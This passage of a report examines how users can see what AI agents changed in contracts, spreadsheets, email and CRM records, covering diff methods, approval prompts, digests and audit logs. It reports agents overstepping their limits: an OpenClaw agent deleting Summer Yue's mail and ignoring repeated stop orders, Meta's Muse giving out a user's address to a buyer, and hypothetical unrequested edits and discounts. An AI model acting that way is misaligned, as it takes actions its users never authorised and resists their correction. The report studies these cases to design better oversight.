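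Important changes also need extra notice. If Hennig had compared his last two drafts, he would have seen the nine new words, but they would have been marked in the same way as the change from "100%" to "one hundred percent (100%)" and the similar change to "95.5%". A simple alert could pick out changed numbers, dates and exceptions. This table applies a comparison and such an alert to the examples above.

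| Change | Comparison with the previous draft | Alert for numbers, dates and exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Hand's exception for two kinds of claim | Shows it | Flags it |
| Nine words in Hennig's definition | Shows them among harmless edits | Misses them, and may flag the rewritten percentages |
| $2 million cut to $1 | Shows it, but not that the promise is now worthless | Flags the number, with the same gap |
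| Provision left out by accident | Shows it only if the previous draft contained it | May miss it |
| Bakery's notice period, 30 to 45 days | Shows it | Flags it |

The alert misses the change that cost Hennig more than $200,000, so it would also need to cover definitions, and probably other things no one has thought of yet. The $1 change is even harder to catch. In California's example, the number is near the front of a 50-page contract and the clause it ruins is near the back. The buyer's lawyer typed the new number but didn't notice its effect on the later clause. To catch this, someone has to check which other clauses depend on the one that changed.

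Comparing drafts also can't catch a mistake that was in the first draft. The National Law Review describes a separation agreement that, as written, entitled a former employee to about $81,000 a week for 34 weeks, or some $2.75 million. A Michigan appeals court upheld a correction to $81,000 in total. If the first draft contained the error, no later comparison would have shown it.

These examples can't show how well redlining works overall, because a dispute reaches court only if somebody missed a change and the loss was worth suing over. When a lawyer spots an unmarked change and phones the other side, no court judgment records it.

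### Where the analogy fails

The lawyers in these cases worked for opposing sides, but an agent works for the user, so its closest counterpart is the user's own lawyer. Under the State Bar of California's draft opinion, lawyers must also keep their own clients informed of significant developments, including a deliberate change to an important term. But a lawyer who corrects the other side's draft to match what the client has already agreed needn't report the correction. The same rule makes sense for an agent, which could restore an agreed price without interrupting the manager but should prominently report a new notice period.

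The court cases depend on what somebody knew or intended. Hand's sworn statement proved that he meant to deceive, and a jury would have had to decide what Ahearn was thinking. A court can't put an agent on the witness stand, and a bar association can't suspend one. It also makes little difference to the bakery whether the agent changed clause 11 through carelessness or for some other reason. The threat of punishment helps keep lawyers honest, but with agents the software has to provide that safeguard, through saved copies and marks that the agent can't switch off.

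Lay users also have no training in redlines, although training alone is not much of a safeguard. Hennig had a lawyer, a five-page agreement and, by Ahearn's account, thirty hours to read it. The bakery's manager has no lawyer at hand. The agent edits the contract and emails it to the mill within ten minutes, so the manager can compare it with the old version only if the software holds the email back.

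## How can edits to a spreadsheet be shown?

To show what an agent did in a spreadsheet, software first has to match the old cells to the new ones, even though inserting a single row moves everything below it. Then it has to separate the agent's edits from the cells that were recalculated because of them, like the 340 in the bakery's price workbook.

### Why comparing by position fails

Suppose the bakery keeps a sales sheet with 200 rows and five columns: customer, net amount, tax rate, tax and total. The first row contains headings, and each of the remaining rows records one sale. People fill in the first three columns, and formulas calculate the last two. An agent inserts a missing sale at row 12, as the manager asked. It also changes the tax rate of the sale in row 50 from 0.20 to 0.02, which nobody asked for.

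The simplest program compares each cell with the old cell at the same address. Rows 1 to 11 match. From row 12 to row 200, the program compares each sale with a different sale, so all 189 rows are mismatched. Row 201 has no old row to match. With five cells in each of these 190 rows, the program flags up to 950 cells, though the real number would be lower because neighbouring sales often have the same tax rate. The wrong rate is one of the flagged cells, but the manager has little chance of noticing it.

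Commercial tools have also lined up cells wrongly when comparing spreadsheets. *Comparing Spreadsheets* (Meerkerk, 2019) tested ten of these tools and found that only three detected inserted rows and columns. One online tool misaligned the cells in a small test file and reported almost all of them as changed.

### Lining up rows and columns

A spreadsheet comparison has to match rows that are nearly the same, and align columns as well as rows. A program could instead treat each row as a line of text and look for the longest common subsequence, as a text diff does. This would find the inserted sale, but it would not match the row with the altered tax rate to its old version. If the agent had inserted a column, no rows would match.

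*SheetDiff* (Chambers, Erwig and Luckey, 2010) presented one of the first methods for comparing spreadsheets. By Meerkerk's account, it finds the row and the column with the most differing cells and tries four changes to the old sheet: deleting that row, deleting that column, or inserting the new sheet's version of either. It keeps the change that leaves the fewest differences and repeats this until the two sheets are similar enough, then lists the remaining differences cell by cell. Because the best next step isn't always part of the best solution, SheetDiff sometimes inserts a row and later deletes it, and occasionally it never finishes.

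RowColAlign, which Harutyunyan and colleagues published in 2012, considers all the possible pairings of rows instead. In essence, it gives each pair a score $m_{i,j}$, the number of cells that old row $i$ and new row $j$ have in common, in the same order. The best total for the first $i$ old rows and the first $j$ new rows is then

$$S_{i,j} = \max\left(S_{i-1,j},\; S_{i,j-1},\; S_{i-1,j-1} + m_{i,j}\right),$$

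starting from 0 when either sheet has no rows. The three options are to treat the old row as deleted, to treat the new row as inserted, or to pair them. The program does the same for columns, then compares the individual cells in whatever it has paired. If a pair of rows is still mostly different, it reports a whole-row change after all.

RowColAlign made no errors in tests on randomly altered sheets. On the hardest sheets, SheetDiff had error rates of 52%, 60% and 96%, depending on how many different values the cells could contain. None of these sheets had formulas, which can affect how a program reports an edit. In the sale with the wrong tax rate, changing the rate also changes the displayed tax and total. Three of the five cells then differ, so the program could report one deleted sale and one inserted sale. If it compared the formulas instead of their results, only the rate would differ,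 and it could report a single edited cell.

RowColAlign is also slow on big sheets. Meerkerk points out that comparing two sheets of 10,000 rows each requires a table with 100 million entries, and that working out each entry takes time too. And it can't recognise when somebody cuts a block of cells and pastes it elsewhere. None of the ten commercial tools could either. When Meerkerk moved a block of ten cells, the tools that correctly compared cells reported ten deletions and ten insertions.

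### Formulas that only moved

Aligning the rows creates a new problem, because Excel adjusted the formulas when the rows moved down. The program now correctly pairs old row 12 with new row 13, but the tax formula in that row has changed from `=B12*C12` to `=B13*C13`. Each of the 189 rows that moved has two formulas, so a program that compares the text of formulas would report 378 edits that nobody made.

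A formula that has only moved looks unchanged if each reference is written relative to the cell that contains the formula. Excel's R1C1 notation does this. In R1C1, the tax formula is `=RC[-2]*RC[-1]` in every row, which means "multiply the cell two columns to the left by the cell one column to the left".

The same notation lets a program group formulas that somebody filled down a column. *An approach for the automated risk assessment of structural differences between spreadsheets* (2009) proposes DiffXL, a method that records a sheet as a list of rectangles. Each entry gives a rectangle's starting row and column, its size, whether it holds values or a formula, and the formula if there is one. If the agent changes the whole tax column to round to the nearest cent, the display can show the change in one line instead of 200. If the agent also types a number over the formula in row 88, the column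 splits into a block of 86 formulas, one number and a block of 113 formulas, which makes the exception easy to find.

FormulaMatch, by Jansen and colleagues, also compares only the distinct formulas in two versions. One of the models they studied had about 100,000 formulas, so a list of every changed cell would not have helped its owner much.

Relative references don't help when a range grows. If a formula on a summary sheet adds up the bakery's sales in E2 to E200, Excel extends the range to E201 when the agent inserts the new sale. The formula has changed, but the agent didn't edit it. Spreadsheet Compare, Microsoft's program for comparing workbooks, puts such formulas in a separate category. Microsoft's *Office 2013 Spreadsheet Compare* calls them "system generated" and defines them as by-products of a structural change, such as adding a row or renaming a sheet. It makes sense to list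 these separately but not to hide them, because the manager may want to check that the sum includes the new sale. If the agent had added the sale below the last row, Excel might not have extended the range. In that case, a comparison wouldn't flag the sum, because its formula wouldn't have changed.

### Four kinds of cell change

Once the rows match and the formulas are in relative form, a program can sort the changed cells into four kinds.

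| Kind of change | Example | What the grid displays |
|---|---|---|
| Edited input | Tax rate typed as 0.02 instead of 0.20 | A new number |
| Edited formula | Tax now rounded to the nearest cent | A new number, or the same one |
| Formula replaced by a fixed number | 180 typed over a formula whose result was 180 | The same number |
| Recalculated result | Tax falls from €200 to €20 because the rate changed | A new number |

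The program should compare what each cell contains before it compares what the cell displays. If both versions contain the same formula but the results differ, the spreadsheet only recalculated the cell. If the old version has a formula and the new one has a number, somebody overwrote the formula, as the agent did when it typed 104,000 into the price workbook.

People often lose formulas even when no agent is involved. Meerkerk cites a study by Xu and colleagues of 47 spreadsheet templates and the 490 workbooks people made from them. People introduced at least one error for 79% of the templates, and missing formulas were the most common type.

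An aligned comparison of the bakery's sales sheet can now show one inserted row and one edited input, with the recalculated totals marked as results of those changes. Suppose the sale with the wrong rate was for €1,000 before tax, the new sale comes to €600 including tax, and sales previously totalled €240,000.

| Change | Before | After | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted row 12 | – | Sale of €600 | Agent |
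| Tax rate, row 51 (formerly row 50) | 0.20 | 0.02 | Agent |
| Tax, row 51 | €200 | €20 | New tax rate |
| Total, row 51 | €1,200 | €1,020 | New tax rate |
| Total sales | €240,000 | €240,420 | New sale and new tax rate |

The last line shows why an edit's effects should appear next to the edit. The manager expected total sales to rise, and they did, because the new sale more than made up for the €180 that the mistake took off the total.

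Spreadsheet Compare uses different colours for typed and calculated values. In an example from Microsoft's *Basic tasks in Spreadsheet Compare*, final fourth-quarter figures replace provisional ones in a workbook. The program marks the new figures in green and the yearly totals that depend on them in blue-green. One total changed both because its inputs were new and because somebody had corrected its formula, which had left out the fourth quarter. Microsoft treats the formula as the more important reason, and a display that gives each cell only one label should do the same, so that readers don't mistake an edited formula for a routine recalculation.

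It also helps if users can filter changes by kind. A finance manager told Meerkerk that formula changes mattered because most errors arise there, and that data changes were uninteresting. An engineer at an investment company wanted a tool that could check whether all formulas were unchanged. Tracelight's *Compare Workbooks* describes a switch that shows or hides recalculated results, so that users can look at the edits alone and then at their effects. For the bakery, hiding the recalculated cells at first seems sensible as long as the main totals stay visible, because the manager might not notice a tax rate of 0.02 but might well wonder why the tax on a €1,000 sale is only €20.

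### On the grid, beside it or on another sheet

Highlighting edited cells on the grid keeps each change next to its headings and neighbouring cells. *Get Your Spreadsheets Under (Version) Control* (Macedo, Moreira and colleagues) describes how Google Sheets turns an earlier version grey and tints the edited cells in their author's colour. This works well for a handful of edits that fit on one screen, but it becomes unreadable when most of the screen is coloured. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) found that highlighting every affected cell overwhelmed people. Highlights can also clash with colours already in the workbook. An Excel add-in mentioned by Macedo and colleagues marks new values in red, so users may mistake cells they had already coloured red for changes.

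A highlight doesn't show the old value either. Spreadsheet Compare shows both values by placing the old and new sheets side by side, with a list of differences underneath. Chambers and colleagues objected to this kind of layout because users have to keep switching between two coloured sheets and remember what they saw. They wanted the changes on a single sheet.

A side pane can show old and new values together while the user works in the current sheet. Excel's Show Changes pane lists the most recent edits first. According to Microsoft's *Show changes made in a workbook*, each entry shows who changed what, where and when, along with the cell's previous value. A bulk edit appears as one card, which the user can open to see the individual changes. Users can limit the list, which goes back 365 days, to one sheet or range.

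The accounting magazine Strategic Finance explained when the pane was new that it recorded typed values and formulas but not recalculated results. The pane would therefore list the bakery's wrong tax rate as one entry and omit the resulting changes to the tax and totals. It also leaves out some other changes. It was still a big improvement on Excel's older Track Changes feature, which prevented users from inserting rows or columns while it was on.

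A pane that lists edits becomes hard to use after a few dozen entries. The edits appear in time order, so edits to one table may be scattered through the list, and users have to look up a cell address such as C51 to see what it refers to. Entries would be easier to read if they used the sheet's headings, for example "Tax rate, Hotel Royal".

Cell notes work well for explaining a few unusual edits. An agent could attach one to a changed tax rate, giving the old value and the reason. But readers normally have to point at a cell to see its note, and showing all the notes at once covers the neighbouring numbers. If there are more than about ten notes, many readers will probably stop opening them. Notes also stay in the workbook, so a customer who receives the file can read them unless someone removes them first.

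A separate change sheet can hold far more changes, because the user can sort and filter them. Spreadsheet Compare can export its results to an Excel file, and the engineer at the investment company wanted such an export as evidence for auditors. With hundreds of rows, a change sheet is readable only if it groups filled-down formulas and separates edits from recalculated results. Even then, the reader sees each change without the cells around it, and the cell addresses go out of date as soon as somebody inserts another row.

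According to Microsoft's *Compare two versions of a workbook by using Spreadsheet Compare*, the tool comes only with Excel for Windows in enterprise plans, so a small bakery may not have it. Wichita State University's *Excel* notes that users can't accept or reject differences in Spreadsheet Compare, as they can in Word's comparison tool. To undo the wrong tax rate, the manager has to correct it in the workbook itself.

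There is little evidence about which display helps people most. Macedo and colleagues built an add-in called SheetGit, in which the user moves a slider to see the differences between two versions one at a time. Nine computer science students used SheetGit and nine used Excel with Spreadsheet Compare. In each of two workbooks, they had to find and correct an error that had appeared in a recent version. SheetGit users were faster on average in both, but the differences could have been due to chance (p = 0.68 and p = 0.12). With so few students, the study could easily have missed a useful advantage. Some SheetGit users corrected the error in an old version and forgot to return to the latest one.

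### How many errors do people find by reading?

Without a display of changes, the manager would have to open the finished workbook and look for mistakes. Researchers have studied this kind of inspection for decades, usually by giving people a spreadsheet with errors they had planted in it. In nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants in total, people found 60% of the errors on average, according to Panko's *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016).

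The average hides big differences between types of error. In a 2004 study by Anderson, 65 people with an average of 6.8 years of spreadsheet experience looked for 15 errors planted in a spreadsheet. Anderson also ran 11 automatic checking tools on the same spreadsheet. The table gives some of the results, as reported in Aurigemma and Panko's *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010).

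| Error | Found by people | Found by tools |
|---|---|---|
| Formula leaves out a variable | 58% | 18% |
| Number 25 typed in place of the reference C25 | 55% | 36% |
| Formula adds the wrong cell | 42% | 55% |
| Typing error in the data | 32% | 0% |
| Number stored as text | 15% | 82% |
| Average of all 15 errors | 37% | 27% |

The bakery's wrong tax rate is a typing error in the data, which only about a third of these people found and none of the tools did. A tool that looks at only one version has no basis for flagging 0.02, since it is a valid number, but comparing it with the old version would show the change immediately.

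Seeded errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones, so Aurigemma and Panko used spreadsheets in which students had made their own mistakes. Other students found 54 of the 97 errors (56%), close to the results with seeded errors. They found 69% of the slips in entering a formula or number and 48% of the mistakes in planning the calculation. Two automatic checkers flagged almost nothing useful. An agent that misunderstands a request makes a planning mistake, and its formulas may otherwise be correct.

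The participants in these experiments knew they were looking for errors, or at least that there might be some. A manager who expects the agent's work to be right would probably find fewer. But the participants had no earlier version to compare with, so the figures are weak evidence of how well people do with a good list of changes.

*An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (Bishop and McDaid, 2008) recorded which cells people selected while they searched a spreadsheet for errors. Thirteen professionals corrected 72% of 42 seeded errors, and 34 accounting and finance students corrected 58%. People who inspected more cells corrected more errors, and the share of cells inspected accounted for about 64% of the variation in how many errors people corrected. This is consistent with some errors surviving because nobody looks at the cell, though more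 careful people may both inspect more cells and correct more errors. Bishop and McDaid also calculated that three students who pooled their findings would have corrected 81% of the errors on average.

Participants sometimes missed an error even after checking the cell that contained it. One formula displayed a warning when expenses exceeded 7,000, although instructions on the spreadsheet gave the limit as 70,000. Only 38% of the professionals corrected it, compared with 58% of the students. Nearly all the professionals had checked that formula exactly twice, so a highlight would have sent most of them back to a cell they had already read. If an agent had changed the limit from 70,000 to 7,000, showing the old and new values side by side would have given them a better chance of noticing the error.

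## How can people see what an agent did in their mailbox?

After an agent edits a bakery's contract or workbook, the manager can compare the file with an older copy and correct it. But once a hotel's mail server accepts an email from the agent, the bakery no longer controls that copy, and the hotel may place or cancel an order because of it. The email also has no earlier version to compare it with, so somebody has to read the email itself, preferably before it goes out.

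The obvious place to look afterwards is the Sent folder, which lists recipients, subjects and times. But if an agent uses the manager's login, its emails are mixed in with the manager's own. Even ordinary automation can cause this confusion. CyberNinja (2026) reported in a post on Microsoft's user forum, *How to trace Viva Insight history / log ?*, that someone seemed to have sent an email from Outlook without knowing it. CyberNinja suspected the "Schedule Send" feature of Viva Insights, a Microsoft add-on, and asked where to find its log. Another user replied that Viva Insights has no history log that users can open.

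### A draft that waits for approval

The most complete way to show users an outgoing email is to display the email itself while they can still stop it. ChatGPT does this with an approval card, which describes the app and the proposed action and has buttons to allow or deny it, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*. In TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*, the tester clicked "Details" to read the exact email, then clicked "Allow", and the message arrived seconds later. If the full text is behind a click, a user in a hurry can presumably allow an email without reading it, so an email card would be better if it showed the recipients and the whole text at once.

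It should also list the files that will actually go out. ChatGPT failed to send an attachment in the same test. If the bakery's agent writes "the contract is attached" and the attachment fails, the text of the email will still look correct to the manager.

Some products collect the drafts in a queue. Expertise AI's *Approvals* describes a tab where users can open each pending email, edit it, and then approve or reject it. The tab also keeps a history of past decisions. Editing lets the user fix one wrong number without having the agent redo the draft. If the agent does write a second draft, word-by-word markup can show how it differs from the first. An approval should cover only the text the user read, so the software should require a new approval if the agent changes the draft afterwards, much as GitHub can cancel an approval when the code changes.

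The drawback is that the manager has to read every draft. At thirty drafts a day, the manager will either lose much of the time the agent saved or start clicking "Allow" without looking.

### Delayed sending and recall

Gmail's Undo Send delays a message for up to 30 seconds, and the sender can cancel it by clicking "Undo" in that time. Outlook can try to recall a message after delivery, but only from mailboxes in the same organisation.

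Half a minute suits a person who has just pressed Send and spotted a mistake. When an agent presses Send, there may be nobody watching. Suppose the manager checks the outgoing mail every $T$ minutes, the agent sends at random times, and the software holds each message for $d$ minutes. The share of messages the manager can still stop is

$$\frac{d}{T} \quad \text{for } d \le T.$$

If the manager checks every four hours, holding each message for 30 seconds before it is sent gives them time to stop 1 in 480, and holding it for an hour gives them time to stop a quarter. To stop any message, they would need a four-hour delay, which is too long for a customer waiting to hear when the bread will come.

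It makes more sense to hold only the messages that could do serious damage, such as those that quote a price to an outsider, and to alert the manager when one is waiting. The alert could go to the manager's phone, since OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, can already text updates to their users, according to the company's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), although the feature was still in beta in October.

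The designer also has to decide what happens if the manager doesn't respond. If the software sends the message when the time runs out, the delay protects only people who happen to look in time. For a discount, the software should hold the message until the manager responds.

### Labels and separate addresses

A label such as "sent by agent" would let the manager filter the Sent folder. It is more reliable for the mail service to apply the label, because an agent that has to label its own mail may not always do so. Nylas, a company that sells email tools to developers, offers accounts meant for agents. Its *Outbound restrictions for Agent Accounts* (2026) describes rules that run on everything such an account sends. A rule can star every reply the agent produces, or block all recipients outside an approved list.

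When a rule blocks an agent's message, Nylas rejects it before it leaves and stores no sent copy, so the Sent folder contains no trace of the attempt. A manager would surely want to know if the agent had tried to write to a competitor, so any list of the agent's mail should include blocked messages.

An approved list also misses an email to the right company but the wrong person. To catch these, Nylas recommends a dry run of at least 14 days, in which the agent writes each message and works out the recipients but sends nothing. The developer checks the addresses by hand. A small bakery is unlikely to do that, but it could have the agent write only drafts for the first two weeks, which would work in much the same way.

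If the agent has its own email address, both the manager and the hotel can tell which messages came from the agent rather than the manager. But the agent's messages then go into its own Sent folder, and the replies go to its own inbox. The manager has to check this second mailbox unless the software copies the sent messages and replies to the manager's mailbox.

### A digest of thirty messages

A digest is a periodic summary of what the agent did, such as all the messages it sent in a day. It suits routine mail that isn't worth approving one by one. Suppose the bakery's agent sends 30 emails on a Wednesday. The nineteenth goes to the Hotel Royal, which has complained about a late delivery. The agent apologises and, without asking anyone, offers 10% off all bread orders in January. The hotel buys about €6,000 of bread a month, so the discount will cost the bakery about €600.

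A chronological digest of subject lines would show "Re: Late delivery on Tuesday" between two other replies. A one-sentence summary might be no better, because "Apologised to the Hotel Royal for the late delivery" is true but leaves out the expensive part of the reply.

Each line needs enough information for the manager to decide whether to open the email:

- **The recipient**, with the name and address of everyone who got a copy, since the right company can still be the wrong person.
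- **Whether anyone is outside the organisation**, because the bakery can't recall those messages.
- **The attachments**, by file name, taken from the message as sent and not from the agent's account of it.
- **Any price or promise**, in the words of the email. A paraphrase can lose the number.
- **A link to the full text**, including the older messages quoted underneath. If the agent forwards a thread in which the mill names its flour price, the hotel can read that too.

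The order of the lines matters about as much as what is in them. In this digest, 3 of the 30 messages went to outsiders and contained a price or promise. Another 4 took attachments to outsiders, 9 were other outside mail, and 14 went to colleagues. The digest can list the outside messages in that order and fold the 14 internal ones into a single line, which makes 17 lines in all. These are the top three:

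| Recipient | Outside? | Attachments | Price or promise, as written | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel Royal, purchasing | Yes | None | "10% off all bread orders in January" | Open |
| Café Linde, owner | Yes | None | "delivery by 7 a.m. on Friday" | Open |
| The mill, sales | Yes | Supply contract | "€520 a tonne", "payment within 45 days" | Open |

The mill comes last because the manager had asked for exactly those terms. Software can check this roughly by searching the manager's instructions for each figure in the email. It finds 520 and 45 but not 10%. The hotel goes above the café because a discount costs money.

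Software can easily detect figures, but a promise may not contain one. "We'll match whatever the other bakery charges" could cost the bakery more than a 10% discount. A language model would probably flag that sentence, but it will miss others, so every message to an outsider should keep its own line, flagged or not. If the software failed to flag the hotel's discount, the email would drop to somewhere between 7th and 16th place, which is bad, but the manager could still find it. Folding away the internal mail is riskier, since that would hide an email telling the whole staff what one of them earns. Messages to large groups should probably stay visible too.

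All of this is an argument about design, and an experiment with real users might well favour fewer columns.

A digest can also arrive too late. If the agent wrote to the hotel at 2 p.m. and the digest comes at 5, the hotel has had three hours to accept. In many legal systems a business can withdraw an offer until the other side accepts it, so by 5 it may be too late for the manager to withdraw the discount with a second email. A message like this should trigger an alert immediately, and the digest can list it again later.

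The link to the full text ideally opens the whole conversation, because a reply like "yes, that's fine" is unclear without the question it answers. MasterInbox, a tool for sales email, has an activity view that separates an agent's drafts from the replies it has sent and links to each conversation.

### Incoming mail

An agent that tidies an inbox creates a different problem, because its work consists of taking things out of view. In the bakery example, the agent archived the mill's original message. That message contained the agreed terms, so it was the best evidence the manager had for checking the new contract. It still exists, but the manager would have to remember it and search for it. Marking a message as read does less damage but removes the bold type that would have told the manager it was new. (A filter or forwarding rule can do the same to mail that hasn't arrived yet.)

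For incoming mail, a digest should start with deletions, then list messages the agent archived before the manager opened them, and end with new labels. Each line needs the sender, the subject, what the agent did and a button to reverse it. Inbox Zero, which makes an email assistant, advises users to label or archive mail rather than delete it while they test an automatic rule, because deleted mail is harder to recover. If a rule goes wrong, users can switch it off and look at its entry in a history. An agent could also keep unwanted mail for a week in a folder called "to be deleted", where the manager can look through it.

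The agent can also hide a message by not mentioning it. A writer for TechRadar let ChatGPT watch incoming mail for an afternoon and opened Gmail only for the three messages it flagged. The alerts were useful, and one was about a changed itinerary for an event the writer had bought tickets for. But someone who looks only at alerts can't tell whether the agent has skipped something important. A short list of the senders and subjects of all the other messages would let them check in a few seconds.

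### Summer Yue's inbox

The best-known failure of this kind happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" lab. Yue was using OpenClaw, which Krebs on Security (2026) describes as an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can act without being prompted. People can give it orders through an ordinary chat app.

Yue asked the agent to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox. The real one was so big that it triggered compaction, in which agent software condenses the earlier conversation to make room for more. By Yue's account, which the programmer Willison (2026) reposted, compaction lost the instruction and the agent began deleting. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an AI-incident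 database entry whose summary is AI-generated, says that hundreds of emails were lost. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) says that the agent deleted files from Yue's Mac, but Yue's own posts are about an inbox.

The chat on Yue's phone displayed the agent's commands as it ran them. One searched the inbox for up to 20 messages. Another had a comment describing a "nuclear option", which was to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of mail to keep. Yue asked what was going on at 6:00 p.m., wrote "Do not do that" a minute later, and had told the agent to stop twice more by 6:03. The agent carried on, and Yue wrote, "I had to RUN to my Mac mini".

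The chat was a decent display. It was live, and one line alarmed Yue enough to object within a minute or so. But the chat showed only the rule the agent was applying, not which emails it was removing. Some of those emails may have been recoverable, because the agent was moving them to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps mail for 30 days.

The chat gave Yue no way to stop the agent except by sending it more messages, and the agent didn't act on them. A stop button has to work from a phone and cut off the agent's access to the mailbox whether or not the agent cooperates. The original instruction also existed only as a sentence in the conversation, so condensing the conversation could remove it. A permission setting in the software that connects the agent to the mailbox would have applied even if the instruction was removed.

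### What current assistants show

Agents from the big companies now have settings like this. ChatGPT users can let it read from a connected account but make it ask before changing anything, or they can let it take "low-risk" actions without asking. OpenAI's help page says some actions, such as sending an email, message, comment or invitation, may need extra review. Some approval prompts include an "Always allow" button, which turns off later prompts for that account. OpenAI doesn't offer this button to members of company workspaces, or for actions that need additional safety review.

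An earlier product, ChatGPT agent, asked for confirmation before it sent an email, as VentureBeat reported at its launch. It also had a "watch mode" that paused sensitive tasks when the user became inactive. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the company has since withdrawn the product in favour of ChatGPT Work. The compliance logs available to companies included the conversation with the agent but not its individual actions. They would have shown a request to write to a customer, but no separate entry for the email.

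OpenAI launched its personal agents, called dots, in September 2026. *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 2 December that subscribers paying $20 a month could now have one. A dot keeps working between conversations, and its user defines what it may do on its own. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that a dot looks for ways to help in the background, using read-only tools. One early tester's dot found a forgotten invoice, prepared it, and sent it after the tester approved. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* says that agents built by companies for their staff need human approval by default for actions that change something, but an agent's author can change that default. An employee using a colleague's agent may therefore not know whether it will ask for approval.

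According to *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta's agent, Muse, checks with the user before it sends an email and provides a complete audit trail of what it has done and what it plans to do. Users can let it read their mail without letting it send any. A separate system called Sentinel decides whether each action may go ahead, must stop or needs the user's permission, so the check doesn't rely on Muse remembering an instruction. Meta's executives told Axios that they didn't want Muse to ask about every small action, because people would start approving requests without thinking. Muse can carry out lower-risk tasks on its own if the user has authorised them before.

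Within three weeks of the launch, a user named Matt Robb posted screenshots of a sale that Muse had arranged on Facebook Marketplace. Muse had haggled with a buyer, agreed a price, given out Robb's address and arranged a pickup, and Robb hadn't realised that anyone was coming. Sood (2026) reported in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that Meta was investigating, and that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used ones that Robb had already given. If Meta's audit trail is as complete as the company says, it probably included the pickup, but Robb had no reason to open it. An agent should alert its user as soon as it gives their address to a stranger.

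In TechRadar's test, Google's Gemini replied that it couldn't send messages directly but could help draft them. The user then has to send the email, so they will at least have had it on screen.

Calendar invitations need the same care as email, since they also reach other people immediately, and cancelling one usually sends everybody a second notice. Anthropic lets Claude's users set each action to always allowed, needs approval or blocked, and gives the example of someone who lets Claude read a calendar freely but wants to approve each invitation. Unlike a new email, a meeting that the agent moves has an earlier version, so a digest can show the change as "Tuesday 10:00, now Thursday 15:00", along with the guests' names and whether any are from outside the organization.

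## What do field histories in business systems reveal about an agent's edits?

The bakery keeps its customer records in a customer relationship management (CRM) system, where each customer has a page of named fields such as "Bread price" and "Billing contact". When someone edits a field, the new value replaces the old one on the page. A field history is a separate log of these edits, and it can show exactly what an agent did to a field. But in some systems an administrator has to choose in advance which fields to log, and the log may attribute an edit to someone who never saw it.

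### From the agent's request to a line on the screen

Suppose the agent raises the Hotel Royal's bread price from €3.00 to €3.10 a loaf. It sends the CRM a request that identifies the record, the field and the new value. The CRM checks that the agent's login has permission to edit the field, then saves the new price. If the CRM tracks that field, it also adds an entry to the history.

| Part of the entry | Content |
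|---|---|
| Record | Hotel Royal |
| Field | Bread price |
| Old value | €3.00 |
| New value | €3.10 |
| Time | 3 November 2026, 10:04 |
| Author | Bakery manager |

The details vary a little between products. Salesforce's *StandardObjectName History*, a reference page for programmers who work with the Salesforce CRM, also lists the field's data type. Yu (2017), in *Salesforce Lightning Reporting and Dashboards*, explains that Salesforce makes a separate entry for each tracked field that changes, so an agent that changes three tracked fields in one step produces three entries.

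A sales representative who opens the hotel's page and finds its history sees a line with the new price, the time and the author. HubSpot, another CRM, shows the history of a single field in the columns "Changed to", "Date" and "Source", according to HubSpot's *View a record's property history*, so the old price is on the line for the previous change.

In the same run, the agent replaced the hotel's billing contact with a name from an email signature. If the CRM tracks that field, the representative sees a second entry from the same minute. Otherwise the representative sees only the price change, which is correct, and can't tell from the history that the agent did anything else.

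### What the systems keep

Salesforce logs a field only after an administrator selects it, and its *Get Started with Field Audit Trail* gives a limit of 20 fields for each type of record. HubSpot's *Export property history* describes a limit on the number of past values instead. In Dynamics 365, Microsoft's family of business applications, an administrator must switch on auditing for the whole system. According to Microsoft's *Manage Dataverse auditing*, doing this from the admin centre's Compliance page also switches it on for common types of record, such as contacts, accounts and quotes.

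| System | Fields in the history | How much it keeps | Who can open it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | Up to 20 per type of record, chosen by an administrator | 18 months on screen, 24 through a program | Users whose page includes the history list |
| HubSpot | All fields on a record | 45 changes to each contact field; 20 for companies, deals and tickets | Users who can open the record, though exports need extra permissions |
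| Dynamics 365 | Those in common types of record, if an administrator switched on auditing from the Compliance page | Everything, unless an administrator sets a time limit | Users with a "View Audit History" privilege |

Salesforce's *Field Audit Trail* describes a paid add-on that raises the limit to 200 fields and keeps the entries until someone deletes them. But only programs can read this archive, so the bakery's manager would need a developer's help.

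An agent can quickly use up HubSpot's history allowance. If it enters a new sales forecast for a deal every hour, the last forecast that a person typed drops out of the history in less than a day. The fields that agents edit most often therefore have histories that cover the least time.

In Dynamics 365, renaming an option in a list can change how old history entries read. In Microsoft's example, a user picks "red" from a list of colours. If an administrator later renames that option "pink", the old entry also reads "pink". Administrators can make the system keep the original label, but that label appears only in the summary of all audit entries, not in the record's own history.

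Field histories are weakest for long text, which agents often write, for example when they summarise a phone call. For fields over 255 characters, Salesforce shows who made the change and when, but not the old or new text, according to Doroftei's *Salesforce Field History Tracking*. In its audit history, Dynamics 365 cuts values off after about 5,000 characters, and according to Microsoft's *Retrieve the history of audited data changes*, users can't restore the text from a shortened entry.

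NetSuite, Oracle's accounting system, keeps even less of a long text field. In an example from Oracle's *System Notes for Changes Made in Text Type Fields*, someone changes "This is a test note." to "This is a new test note." The history shows "Old: 20 Chars" and "New: 24 Chars". If an agent changed "payment within 30 days" to "payment within 45 days", the character count would stay the same, and an accountant couldn't tell from the history what had changed.

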